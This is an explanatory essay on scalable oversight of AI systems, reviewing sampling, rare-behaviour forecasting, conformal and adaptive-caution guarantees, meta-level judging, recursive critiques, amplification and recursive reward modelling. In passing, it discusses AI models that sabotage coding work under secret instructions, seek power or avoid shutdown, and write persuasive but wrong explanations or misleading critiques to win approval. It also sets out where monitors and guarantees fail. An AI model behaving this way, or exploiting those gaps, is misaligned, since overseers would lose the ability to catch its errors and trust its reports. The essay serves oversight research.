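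The result has held up, with some qualifications. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig) pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The median sample was 20 draws, and in 36% of cases people never saw at least one of the possible outcomes. When one option was safe and the other risky, the choices of people who sampled and people who read the odds differed by about 20 percentage points. The gap was much smaller when both options were risky. An overseer who can either approve a distribution or keep a safe default faces a choice of the safe-versus-risky kind. Small samples were the main cause of the gap, but some of it remained even when sampling error was close to zero. For events with a probability of 5% or less, *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff,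 2021) put the average gap at 13.3 points.

If 20 randomly drawn plans include no bad ones, the rule of three gives 95% confidence only that the rate of bad plans is below about 15%. If the company then takes the top 1% of plans, the c/q bound is 15%/1%, which is above 100%, so it doesn't limit the share of bad plans among those taken.

People pay only slightly more attention to rare events when the events are terrible. In *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* (Mason, Ludvig and colleagues, 2023), 250 students chose repeatedly between pairs of doors and saw the outcomes of both after each choice. In the second half of the session, they preferred a 10% chance of losing 40 points, the worst loss in the game, to a certain loss of 4 in 79% of choices, although both options lost 4 points on average. They neglected the rare bad outcome more when it was merely winning nothing, taking the gamble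 in 91% of choices.

How an organisation asks the question may matter too. *Self‐truncated sampling produces more moderate covariation judgment and related decision* cites evidence that people tend to overestimate how often rare events occur, yet give them too little weight when making choices. If so, it is safer to have a judge report how many bad plans she saw and let a formula decide whether to approve the distribution.

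People's sampling habits can also help them find new kinds of failure. Spektor and Wulff (2024), in *Predecisional information search adaptively reduces three types of uncertainty*, analysed over a million draws from gambles by more than 2,500 people and found that 47.5% of the people searched mainly for outcomes they had not seen yet. But most of these gambles had at most two outcomes per option, so people could often tell when they had seen everything, whereas a distribution over hiring plans has no such limit.

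Gambles are also much simpler than plans. The payoff appears on the screen, so nobody can misread a disaster as a success. These experiments therefore show how people weigh the bad cases they notice, but don't test whether people would miss bad cases in a plan. An organisation can largely correct for errors in how people weigh the cases they notice by fixing the sample size in advance and doing the arithmetic.

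### Choosing which examples to show

A judge could read a better selection of plans instead of more plans. Researchers have tested this idea with *policy summaries*, short sets of clips meant to convey how an agent behaves in general. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), 77 people watched clips of three agents playing the arcade game Frogger and rated how far each agent could get and how much help it needed. The paper compares 11 ways of choosing the clips by checking these ratings against the agents' results in 2,000 test games. In the table, 0 means the ratings differed between the three agents in the same way as their real performance, and 1 means the two patterns had nothing in common.

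| Clips shown | Error about how far the agents get | Error about how much help they need |
|---|---|---|
| Common situations | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Rare situations | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Common and rare situations | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Favourable moments | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Difficult moments | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Favourable and difficult moments | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| One clip of every kind | 0.52 | 0.24 |

With only three agents, small differences in the table mean little, but some of the differences are large. People who saw common situations ranked the agents' progress correctly but badly misjudged which of them needed help. People who saw rare situations did the reverse. Viewers were about equally confident whichever clips they saw, so nobody could have told from their confidence that the selection was misleading.

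The results fit Demski's advice to look at both typical and untypical members of a distribution, since the mixture of common and rare situations gave small errors on both questions. But showing one clip of every kind worked badly. Half of those clips showed rare situations or moments when the agent was uncertain, so people underestimated the agents. A selection can show what an agent does without showing how often. *Interestingness Elements* suggests adding figures on overall performance to the clips, and someone judging hiring plans would likewise need to know how common each example is.

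A good selection can also help people improve an agent. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), participants corrected an agent as it learned. Those who saw clips of the most notable differences between its versions ended with an average score of 9.77, against 9.02 for those who saw random clips and 8.11 for a control group. However, the researchers designed the task so that people could spot bad actions fairly easily, and a subtly illegal hiring plan is harder to spot.

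Someone also has to choose what the judge sees. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) proposes showing people an agent's *critical states*, the moments when its choice of action matters most. Such methods usually find those moments using the agent's own estimates, as *Interestingness Elements* did for the favourable and difficult ones. If the value function has no term for breaking the law, it will not mark the choice between a legal and an illegal screening rule as critical, and the summary will leave out the plans the judge most needs to see.

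### Forecasting what a small sample missed

Counting each draw in a random sample only as good or bad wastes information. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) instead estimates, for each request to a language model, the probability that the model would respond with a particular bad behaviour, even if it behaved well when tried. A few requests in a sample may be much more likely to produce the behaviour than the rest, and the probabilities for the most dangerous ones follow a pattern that can be used to predict how dangerous the worst request in a much larger set will be.

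Let p be the probability of the bad behaviour for the riskiest 1 in n requests. The method assumes that −log₁₀ p falls by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. In an invented example, the riskiest 1 in 100 requests to the hiring assistant has a one-in-a-million chance (10⁻⁶) of producing an illegal plan, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 has a chance of 10⁻⁴. The value of −log₁₀ p has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling at that rate, it will be about 2.7 for the riskiest 1 in 10,000 and 1.8 for the riskiest 1 in 100,000, which is a chance of about 1.7%. A person could therefore have predicted a serious problem at larger scale from a sample of 1,000 requests that produced no illegal plan.

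Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances, and on choices in which a model sought power or tried to avoid being shut down. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried for misuse, 72% of forecasts were that close, and only 34% were too low. This is impressive accuracy for events that had not yet happened, but a factor of ten matters when the margin is already small. If the estimate of c is ten times too low, a quantilizer with an apparent risk of 1 in 1,000 may have an actual risk of 1 in 100.

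The method assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the sample, and Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users change their behaviour. It also works only if the sample already shows signs of the rare failures. The forecast uses only the ten riskiest requests in the sample, so it may miss failures that a different mechanism causes in one request in a million. Someone also has to specify the bad behaviour in advance in a form that a computer can check. In most of the tests, the researchers calculated the probability of a particular harmful text directly from the model. When they sampled responses instead, they needed 100 to 500 for each request and searched them for a keyword. The method saves a great deal of human reading, but it doesn't address errors that the judge can't recognise.

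### Searching for bad plans

Developers can also search for bad plans deliberately, which in the best case reduces the sample they need by a known factor. If a search method draws every bad plan at least k times as often as the original distribution does, then n draws with no bad plans limit the original rate of bad plans to 3/(kn). With k = 100, the head of personnel needs 3,000 draws instead of 300,000. Reading only the top 1% saves effort in the same way, because each plan in that group becomes 100 times as likely to be drawn.

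The assumption is that the search makes *every* kind of bad plan more likely, and usually nobody can check this. Jones and colleagues discuss two ways of searching: optimising the wording of requests, and training the model further until it shows the behaviour being sought. Both can miss bad cases by searching in the wrong place or stopping at a poor solution, and both can find cases so rare that they would never come up in practice. Failing to find a bad plan is therefore weak evidence that a distribution is safe, and finding one doesn't show that the distribution is too dangerous to use. But an example of a bad plan can still teach a judge to recognise that kind of error.

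Forecasts can make searching more efficient. Jones and colleagues used them to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many attack requests from a cheaper model or fewer from a better one. This method identified the more productive model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was more productive in most cases. Its accuracy rose to 79% when the choice made more than a hundredfold difference.

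### Guarantees from a limited number of verdicts

A third approach is to have an AI system judge most of the plans and a person judge the rest. *Conformal* methods use a limited set of human verdicts to decide when the AI's verdict is safe to accept.

In the simplest version, the head of personnel and the AI each judge the same 99 random plans, and the AI also reports how confident it is in each verdict. Each plan gets an error score, which is the AI's confidence if it disagreed with her and zero if it agreed. The developers sort the 99 scores and take the 95th smallest as a threshold. From then on, they accept the AI's verdict on a new plan only if its confidence is above the threshold, and otherwise ask her. If the new plan comes from the same source as the 99, its error score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100. The AI can be both wrong and confident enough to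 be accepted only if that score lands in the top five, and the chance of that is at most 5%. This holds even if the AI is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, although the developers would then have to ask her about more plans.

*Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extended this idea to an AI judge that learns from each human answer. Such learning would normally invalidate the threshold. The method uses the same answers for training and calibration, and corrects for having chosen which cases to ask about. On videos of workplace hazards, with a 5% limit on errors, it sent 21.7% of cases to a human, compared with 57.1% for a method that set a threshold without learning.

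The guarantee assumes that cases arrive independently from a fixed distribution and that the human is always right. The experiments used a benchmark's reference labels in place of human judgments, so they did not test what happens when people make mistakes. The limit also applies only to the average error rate over all cases. A system could meet a 5% limit and still be wrong about every catastrophic plan if such plans made up 1% of the total.

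Conformal methods also need many human verdicts to guarantee that errors are rare. To guarantee an error rate of 1 in 100,000, the simple version needs at least 99,999 verdicts. With fewer, no score ranks high enough to serve as a threshold, so the method has to send every case to a person. Zhang and colleagues tested error limits between 2.5% and 10%.

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) dropped the assumption of a fixed distribution. Their system chooses among several actions, one of which is a harmless fallback such as doing nothing. Several overseers, which can be weak AI models, score every action. For each action, the system adds up how far the overseers' scores differ from their scores for the fallback, multiplies the total by a level of caution, λ, and subtracts the result from the action's usefulness. It then takes the action with the highest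 remaining value.

After each decision, the level of caution λ changes by η(ℓ − α), where α is the target violation rate, η sets the size of the adjustments, and ℓ is 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise. With a 5% target, caution rises by 0.95η after a violation and falls by 0.05η after a clean decision, so 19 clean decisions cancel out one violation. In the long run, this keeps violations at or below 5% of decisions. Overman and Bayati prove that over T decisions the number of violations is at most αT + (λ* − λ₀)/η + 1, where λ₀ is the starting level of caution and λ* is a level at which the system always chooses the fallback. The bound holds even if an adversary picks the situations. The violation rate was close to the target in tests with a coding agent that had secret instructions to sabotage some of its work, and in text games with moral choices. However, the coding agent solved fewer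 problems as the target became stricter.

This method needs a harmless fallback, overseers whose scores distinguish that fallback from every other action, and someone who notices each violation. A company that has to hire someone may not have a harmless fallback, and an illegal rule may go unnoticed. The method also learns from harm that has already happened. If it starts with no caution, the bound allows at least one violation however low the target is, and Overman and Bayati say the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

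Both methods count only the errors that someone or something detects. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) describes a controller that lets a language model answer only when the estimated risk is low enough. The paper states that its guarantee covers failures that an automatic verifier measures, not harms outside the verifier's scope. If the head of personnel replaced the verifier, a 5% limit would mean that the AI disagrees with her on at most 5% of plans. If she and the AI both approved the illegal pay formula, the method would record a correct verdict.

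## Does judging get harder or easier at higher levels?

Judging a distribution by sampling is slow because the judge still has to read plans one at a time. She could save most of that work by judging the rule behind the plans. For example, the head of personnel could read a one-page description of how the assistant scores candidates and decide whether the scoring is right, without reading any hiring plans. This works only if people can predict what a general rule will do in particular cases.

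Commenting on Demski's recursive quantilizer, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah wrote that the design relied heavily on people giving good feedback at arbitrarily high levels, which he doubted they could do. His impression was that people thinking at a meta-level often miss important considerations they would find obvious in a concrete case, though he added that it was hard to be sure without examples. Demski agreed that this was a significant barrier.

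*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* seems to predict the opposite. It hypothesises that criticising a critique is easier than writing the critique, and that each further level of critique is easier still. The researchers compare this to a company whose managers assess their subordinates' assessments without going into the details. If the comparison holds for every kind of higher level, the head of personnel's job should get easier as she moves up.

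### Rules and cases

Courts face a version of Shah's problem, because they sometimes rule on a law in general terms and sometimes through one person's case. In *Legal decision-making and the abstract/concrete paradox*, Struchiner, Almeida and Hannikainen (2020) asked laypeople and professional judges legal questions in both forms. Both groups sometimes reached opposite conclusions about the abstract question and the concrete case. In *Do Formalist Judges Abide By Their Abstract Principles?*, Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021) repeated the Brazilian experiment with Polish judges, law students and students of other subjects.

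There were three levels of detail, and each Polish participant read four disputes at just one of them. In one dispute, the state pays only for medicines on an official list unless the health minister agrees to an exception. In the abstract version, the question was whether courts should overturn the minister's refusals when particular people need an unlisted drug. A concrete version described a woman who could not afford her treatment and was suing the minister. The most detailed version added her name, age, home town and illness, and the name of the drug, none of which matters in law.

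The human-dignity dispute was about whether the state may stop people from making choices that seem to harm them. For that dispute, the table shows the share of participants who would let the state interfere. For the others, it shows the share who would have a court overturn an official decision that followed a clear rule.

| Dispute | Abstract question | Unnamed person | Named person |
|---|---|---|---|
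| Medication | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Police | 28% | 29% | 39% |
| Exam | 39% | 39% | 49% |
| Human dignity | 20% | 61% | 53% |

Across all four disputes, Bystranowski and colleagues estimated that people favoured intervention 36% of the time in the abstract, 44% for an unnamed person and 48% for a named one. Most of this difference comes from the dignity dispute. The averages for the other three, in the same order, are 42%, 39% and 46%, which show no clear trend, and in the medication dispute people were, if anything, more generous in the abstract. This may be because the abstract question already mentions that people need the drug, so the woman's story adds little that matters. If so, abstraction does less harm when the person who writes the general question has thought of the relevant consideration. A judge of AI systems can't count on that, because she is supposed to catch the considerations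 that nobody thought of.

Legal training did not help much. Bystranowski and colleagues expected Polish judges to be more consistent than Brazilian ones because Polish legal culture puts more weight on the letter of the law. They surveyed 133 law graduates in the two countries, whose ratings of their own judges matched this expectation. But the gap between abstract and concrete verdicts was about as large in Poland as in Brazil, and the researchers found no sign that it was smaller among judges than among laypeople. The evidence about judges alone is weaker because only about 70 took part. These judges intervened significantly more often for an unnamed person than in the abstract, but the difference for a named person was not significant.

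Shah's objection assumes that the concrete verdict is the better informed one. These experiments can't confirm that, because the disputes have no known correct answers. Empathy also affects the verdicts. In the Brazilian study the gap was largest among the most empathetic people, and in Poland more empathetic people favoured intervention somewhat more often at every level of detail. A judge who is moved by one claimant may have noticed something the rule leaves out, or she may be favouring a person she can picture over others she can't. Sympathy can also go to the person at fault. Bystranowski and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which students deciding a single civil dispute were more lenient to whoever had caused the harm than students setting a remedy for all future disputes of that kind. When Struchiner and colleagues showed people both versions of a question, they found no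 single pattern in whether people stood by their differing answers.

The disagreement matters for training whichever verdict is right. In another experiment that Bystranowski and colleagues describe, people approved of both deterrence and retribution when asked about punishment in general. But when the same people chose a punishment in a concrete case, they responded to the seriousness of the offence and largely ignored what matters for deterrence, such as how likely offenders are to get caught. A system would learn to value deterrence from their general principles but not from the punishments they chose. Someone who gives feedback at both levels may therefore be teaching two different sets of values without knowing it.

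### Criteria that change when people see the work

A closer test comes from people who set criteria for grading an AI system's work. A grading criterion is a small value function, so deciding whether it is good is a meta-level judgment. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine software practitioners grade an AI system that picked out well-known people and other entities from 100 tweets. The practitioners chose criteria and marked some of the outputs good or bad. A tool called EvalGen then turned each criterion into several possible checks, either short programs or instructions for a language model, and kept the check that agreed best with the person's marks.

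Marking outputs changed the criteria that five of the nine practitioners had in mind. They wanted to add criteria when they came across a new kind of bad output, and they also reinterpreted existing ones. The researchers call this *criteria drift* and describe it as a catch-22, because the practitioners needed criteria to mark outputs but had to mark outputs to work out their criteria. Two people marked some outputs before choosing any criteria, and one of them found rules they could not have worked out from the instructions alone. Another, who had started with the criteria, said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

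This is what we would expect if Shah's objection is right. The practitioners were experienced and were using their own criteria on a simple task, yet over half could not settle on good rules until they had seen cases.

The practitioners also interpreted the same criterion differently. All of them had one against hashtags in the output. For a tweet containing "#Nike", one wanted the system to leave Nike off its list, while another wanted Nike listed without the hash sign. Rereading the criterion would not have revealed this disagreement to either of them. EvalGen gave both the same program, which checked for the hash character and so suited only the second.

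The practitioners' way of checking finished rules also had a gap. EvalGen showed them every output with the result of every check. Eight of the nine looked mainly at outputs that had failed a check, to see whether the check was too strict. Only one went through the table row by row, which is how someone would find bad outputs that had passed. If the head of personnel reviewed the assistant's legal screening as the eight did, she would read the plans it rejected and miss the illegal pay formula it let through.

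Shankar and colleagues also measured how well approved criteria work. They graded all the outputs of two other systems themselves, chose sensible criteria and had EvalGen build checks from them. For summaries of medical conversations, the checks caught a third of the bad outputs and wrongly failed 10% of the good ones. For product descriptions, they caught 73% of the bad outputs but wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. Some of these errors came from GPT-4, which wrote the checks, and a current model would probably write better ones. Still, people who approve a reasonable list of criteria clearly can't assume that the resulting checks will agree with their own verdicts.

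Drift doesn't always improve the criteria. Two practitioners began by failing any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. They may have realised that the strict rule was pointless, or lowered their standard to what the system could manage. The researchers suspect that more time would not settle such criteria, because people were adapting them to the behaviour they were supposed to assess.

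In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024), five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten laypeople wrote criteria for AI answers after reading only the request, then revised them after reading three answers. Seeing the answers helped people notice things they had missed. One dietitian ruled out paleo diets and carb cycling only after an answer recommended them. None of the dietitians wrote criteria beforehand about whether an answer was understandable, but they wrote an average of 4.2 each afterwards.

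But people also turned features of the answers they had just read into requirements. One answer opened by stating that a breakfast cereal was a poor choice for the user, and a dietitian then added a criterion that answers should say this right away. Criteria from experts, laypeople and language models became more similar after all three groups had read the same answers. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that part of what looks like learning may be overfitting to the examples.

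Their results also count against the strongest reading of Shah's objection. The experts did much of their best work before seeing any answers. The dietitians set numerical limits for added sugar, protein and fibre, and the teachers listed the solution methods that a good hint should mention. Seeing the answers mostly prompted them to think about layout and readability. Experts can apparently state what they know in general terms, at least for familiar tasks where they know the usual mistakes, but they are worse at anticipating what an unfamiliar system will do. Neither study checked whether the later criteria identified bad answers more accurately than the earlier ones, so it is unknown how much seeing the answers helped.

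Some people recognise this limit in themselves. In the preliminary study for *ValiAssist* (2026), a tool for checking AI-written feedback on students' programs, instructors could not verify that a criterion would work beyond the case that had prompted it, and they hesitated to apply it widely. Their hesitation was a better response than the confident approval that people gave to flawed plans in *Plan-Then-Execute*. To address the problem, the tool highlights the text that matched each condition in a criterion, so that instructors can see why the criterion changed a piece of feedback.

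An overseer could use the same remedy at the first meta-level. The developers would show the head of personnel the plans whose rank a scoring rule changes most, instead of describing the rule to her. She would probably notice more, but her criteria would then depend on which plans she saw. If the assistant chose them, it could make its own habits look normal before she had decided what to forbid.

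### How deep can people go?

People might also fail at high levels because they lose track. Shah asked Demski to suppose that people could give no useful feedback at level six or above, and one obvious possible reason is limited working memory. Psychologists have tested a similar ability by telling people a story and asking what one character thinks another believes about a third. Experiments in the 1990s suggested that most people go wrong at about the fifth nested mental state. In 2015, researchers reported that people could follow at least seven, and that watching the scene acted out seemed easier than hearing it described.

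Demski's second meta-level is much less deeply nested than that. The head of personnel has to ask whether the learning method would correctly judge whether the value function scores plans correctly, which is no more deeply nested than ordinary office gossip. If she fails at this level, it is unlikely to be because she lost track of the nesting. But the comparison with stories makes her task look easier than it is, because following a chain of beliefs is easier than judging whether each one is true, and the characters in the stories have familiar human motives, which a learning method does not.

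### Critiques of critiques

The evidence that judging can get easier comes from an experiment in which people always had the concrete case in front of them. In *Recursive Self-Critiquing*, 32 people with bachelor's degrees, most of them experienced full-time data annotators, worked on five tasks, each with 64 multiple-choice questions from Chinese examinations.

At the first stage, a person answers the question and explains the answer. A first-order critic reads the question and two of these answers, says what is right or wrong with them, and gives their own answer. A second-order critic reads all of that plus two first-order critiques, and answers the question again. A third-order critic also gets two second-order critiques. The researchers assigned people to stages at random, allowed up to 20 minutes per question and barred outside references.

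An example from the instructions shows how a critique can help. The question asks which of four options does not reflect the value of traditional crafts, according to a passage. One person picks option A and another picks option B, which mentions medical pottery. A critic points out that the passage mentions only household pottery. The next critic can check that phrase in a few seconds, whereas the people who first answered had to find it in the full passage.

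Accuracy rose at every stage:

| Task | Answer | First-order critique | Second-order critique | Third-order critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 67.2% |
| High-school mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 93.8% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | not tested |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | not tested |
| Civil-service reasoning | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | not tested |

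The work mostly got quicker too. In Chinese reading, the average time fell from 17.8 minutes for an answer to 10.3 for a second-order critique, though in mathematics it barely changed. People's confidence rose or held steady from each stage to the next.

More people have worked on a question by the time it reaches a later stage, so some improvement is expected. To allow for this, the researchers compared critiques with majority votes that took about the same effort. A second-order verdict requires five pieces of work (two answers, two critiques and the final critique), so they compared it with a vote among five answers and a vote among three first-order critiques of the same two answers. A third-order verdict requires seven pieces of work, so they compared it with larger votes. The next table compares the critiques with whichever vote did best. The leads include fractions of a question because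 the voting results are averages.

| Task and order | Critique | Best vote for the same effort | Lead, in questions out of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English reading, second | 60.9% | 60.8% | 0.1 |
| Mathematics, second | 90.6% | 86.6% | 2.6 |
| Chinese reading, second | 84.4% | 84.4% | 0 |
| Figure puzzles, second | 79.7% | 78.1% | 1.0 |
| Civil-service reasoning, second | 85.9% | 84.9% | 0.7 |
| English reading, third | 67.2% | 63.3% | 2.5 |
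| Mathematics, third | 93.8% | 91.2% | 1.7 |

These leads are small. No higher-order critique did worse than a vote, which is mildly encouraging, but a few different answers would have changed that. The gains from second to third order are similarly fragile, at four questions in English and two in mathematics. Even if the third-order critics in English corrected four answers and spoiled none, that would happen by chance one time in 16, as often as four coin tosses all land heads.

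Counting every piece of work as equal puts the critiques at a slight disadvantage. In Chinese reading, the whole second-order chain took about 74 minutes, compared with 77 for three critiques of two answers and 89 for five separate answers. The critiques matched the best vote there in slightly less time.

The first critique is a much more convincing improvement than the later ones. A first-order verdict takes only three pieces of work, yet it did about as well as a vote among five answers, beating it on three tasks and losing on two. The critics were also not just picking the more popular answer. In mathematics, someone who followed the majority of the verdicts in front of them and guessed on ties would have scored 66.4% at the first order and 81.3% at the second, well below what the critics achieved. So people do seem able to judge a worked answer better than they can produce one, and the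 critics seem to have added something of their own, but the evidence that each further order makes the task easier is weak.

### When an AI system writes the critiques

An overseer will usually read critiques written by an AI system, so the researchers ran a second experiment with harder questions, on which the AI models outperformed the annotators. A small (7B) and a larger (72B) version of the model Qwen2.5 wrote the answers and all the critiques except the last, which a person wrote.

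| Questions and model | Person answering alone | Judging AI answers | Judging AI critiques | Judging AI critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, 7B | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, 72B | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

Accuracy fell in three of the four settings when people went from judging critiques to judging critiques of critiques. These falls are as fragile as the earlier gains. They were one, three and two questions, and the fourth setting gained five. Across the four settings, people got 159 of 256 questions right when they judged answers, 165 when they judged critiques, and 164 when they judged critiques of critiques. Nearly all the improvement over working alone came from seeing the AI model's answers, and the two levels of critique changed accuracy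 little.

People added something to a system that was better than they were. In ten of the 12 comparisons, they were more accurate than the AI outputs they were judging, by 1.6 to 8.6 percentage points. This result is useful for oversight, but the choice of questions limits it. The researchers removed every question that the model always got right or always got wrong, because uniform answers would leave the critics nothing to compare. The experiment therefore doesn't cover the questions on which a model most needs an overseer, which are the ones it always gets wrong.

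A third experiment, in which each model critiqued its own answers and then its own critiques, suggests what might happen on such questions. The researchers sorted the results by whether the two inputs to a critique were right. When both were wrong, Gemma 2 9B reached the correct answer 13.6% of the time at the first order, 4.8% at the second and 2.7% at the third, while Qwen2.5 14B stayed between 1.1% and 1.6%. When one input was right and the other wrong, both models did about as well as a coin toss at every order.

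These models were small and are now long out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence of what current models can do. The way they failed is still a concern, because an error that both inputs share looks like agreement, and each further order adds another layer of apparent agreement. Voting has the same weakness.

People were probably better at correcting shared errors. In the mathematics task, 33.7% of first answers were wrong, so two independent answers to the same question would both be wrong at least 11% of the time on average (0.337² ≈ 0.11), or on about seven of the 64 questions. Shared errors are even more common because some questions are harder than others. Yet the third-order critics got only four questions wrong, so unless the sample was lucky, they must have answered a few questions correctly when both earlier answers were wrong. They could do this because they still had the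 original question and could solve it themselves.

### Why this does not test meta-levels

The experiment also can't answer Shah, because every critic, at every order, answers the original multiple-choice question, with more notes to work from each time. At the first meta-level, the critic would instead have to say whether a rule for judging answers is right for all 64 questions, including those she has not seen.

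The experiment also doesn't directly measure whether a critique of a critique is easier to get right, because the researchers scored only the final answer to the exam question, not whether the critics had correctly identified the flaws in earlier critiques. A second-order critic could misunderstand both critiques, solve the problem independently and be counted as successful, or find a real flaw in a critique and still choose the wrong option.

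The people who wrote the critiques were also trying to help. Their instructions asked for clear reasoning and a fair assessment of both sides, and neither they nor the AI models had any incentive to mislead readers. A model trained to win approval would have that incentive, and could write critiques that draw attention away from the decisive phrase in the passage. In debate, a related proposal, two systems argue for opposing answers, partly so that each will expose the other's misleading arguments.

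No replication with people seems to have appeared by late 2026. The closest later work, *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), replaces the human critic with a weak AI model that advises a stronger one. The strong models improved on tests of reasoning and alignment, which supports the idea that a critic can help without being able to solve the task, as long as it points towards a helpful revision and avoids misleading ones. But the improvement depended on the quality of the critiques, and the training method kept only the good ones, so the method needs a way to tell good critiques from bad. The study did not test critiques of critiques.

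Shah's objection and the critique hypothesis can therefore both be right. A critique helps the judge assess a case that she can still see, but at a meta-level she usually no longer sees the case. Criteria drift suggests that this is a serious problem even one level up, with a simple task and rules that people wrote themselves. No experiment has measured how quickly accuracy falls beyond that level.

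Such an experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could give people a critic's instructions and a few examples of its work, then ask them to predict which of the remaining questions a reader would answer correctly with the critic's advice. The answer key would show how well they had judged the critic. Giving some people only the instructions and others only the examples would show how much accuracy people lose without examples. To test the next level, researchers could ask people to judge a method for choosing between critics, using the same questions and answer key.

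## Does help from trained assistants keep human judgment accurate?

People seem to lose accuracy when they judge rules instead of cases, so some proposals keep them judging individual pieces of work, with help from systems trained on their earlier verdicts. If each round of assistance makes the verdicts more accurate, people may eventually judge work far beyond what they could judge alone. But if people simply agree with the assistant, the next assistant will be trained on its errors.

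### Splitting a question among copies

In *iterated amplification*, a person answers hard questions with the help of copies of the system in training. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed it for tasks that a single person can neither do nor judge, such as managing the security of a large computer network. Each round goes as follows:

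1. The person takes a question and asks the current model a smaller question that would help her answer it.
2. The model answers, and she asks further subquestions, up to a fixed number.
3. She combines the replies into an answer to the original question.
4. The next model trains to give that answer directly, without the subquestions.

To save her time, another model learns to imitate how she splits questions and combines replies, and it produces most of the training examples.

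At first the model answers at random, so it can learn only what the human can answer unaided. She can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into ones the model has learned to handle, and the model learns to answer those too. Suppose she always asks four subquestions and the model copies her perfectly. After five rounds, each of the model's answers replaces 341 pieces of work she would otherwise do herself (1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256).

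The argument that help from trained assistants keeps human judgment accurate is inductive. A person can answer easy questions well without help. If the current model answers subquestions well, the person can use it to answer harder questions well, and the next model can learn to answer those harder questions well too.

This step fails if the subquestions don't settle the original question. To decide whether a hiring plan is sound, the head of personnel may ask what it costs, whether it will fill the posts and whether the screening is fair, but she won't ask about a pay rule she has never heard of. The next model then learns to answer without considering that rule, and further rounds don't correct this.

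The step can also fail in training, because the model learns from the person's final answers and not from how she reached them. Christiano and colleagues note that it may learn to solve the task in a totally different way. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a variant in which the person also inspects the model, again with its help, whenever the training target changes.

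Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five artificial problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The model learned almost as quickly as it did from correct answers, and it needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, compared with tens of millions of correct answers. However, a hand-written program split the questions instead of a person. The results show that rounds can build on one another when the splits are right, but Christiano and colleagues say the results don't show whether people can split real tasks.

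### Judging with the last assistant's help

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) introduced *recursive reward modelling*, in which a person judges work instead of answering questions. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes the sequence. The person trains the first agent with unaided feedback. That agent helps her evaluate a second agent on harder tasks, the second helps her evaluate a third, and so on. For example, a head of personnel might train an agent to check salary budgets, use its reports to judge an agent that writes hiring plans, and use that agent to judge one that reorganises whole departments. Each agent trains on a reward model fitted to her judgments, which are assisted after the first round, so every round also rewards whatever wins her approval.

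The induction relies on judging being easier than doing. Leike and colleagues assume this holds for many tasks but not for yes-or-no questions, where the evaluator more or less has to work out the answer herself to judge whether "yes" is right. They expect the advantage to return if the learner must also explain its answer, since checking an explanation is typically easier than writing one. This is plausible when the explanation is honest, but a learner trained on her approval may learn to write explanations that persuade her of wrong answers. *AI Alignment* adds that people would need tools to see inside both the agent and the reward model to prevent deceptive behaviour.

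### Judging work in pieces

Some work is too long to judge all at once, even if each part is easy to judge. Yan and Lipton (2024), in *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, asked what a learner can achieve when people can judge only pieces up to a certain size. In their example, an essay has ten arguments of 200 words each, and people can reliably judge at most 200 words at a time. One part of the learner chooses the sequence of arguments, and other parts write the passages.

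If people give numerical scores, they need to score only the passages. Each passage also earns a large bonus for making its assigned argument, because a well-written passage that goes off topic can ruin everything after it. If each word can earn up to one point, the bonus under the theory is at least 4,000 points, twice what all the words in the essay can earn, so better style can't make up for missing the assigned argument.

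Yan and Lipton then bound the learner's *regret*, the total amount by which its scores fall short of the best possible scores during training. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this regret is at most the sum of R + T√N over all subtasks, where R is the regret on one subtask, N is the number of attempts at it, and T is the number of steps in the whole task. The errors on different passages therefore add rather than multiply. Because √N grows more slowly than N, the average shortfall per essay shrinks with training, as long as the learner keeps improving on each subtask.

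Developers mostly collect comparisons instead of scores, and then judging passages may not be enough. Comparing two versions of the same passage shows which is better, but not whether the essay should have made a different argument, so people have to compare outlines as well. They can judge an outline by how well the current system would write it up, which requires them to keep track of the system's ability. Or they can imagine that every passage turns out perfectly, which is easier but introduces a bias. Halving the part of the error that depends on passage comparisons takes four times as many of them if people judge outlines by the system's current ability, and 16 times as many if they imagine perfect passages.

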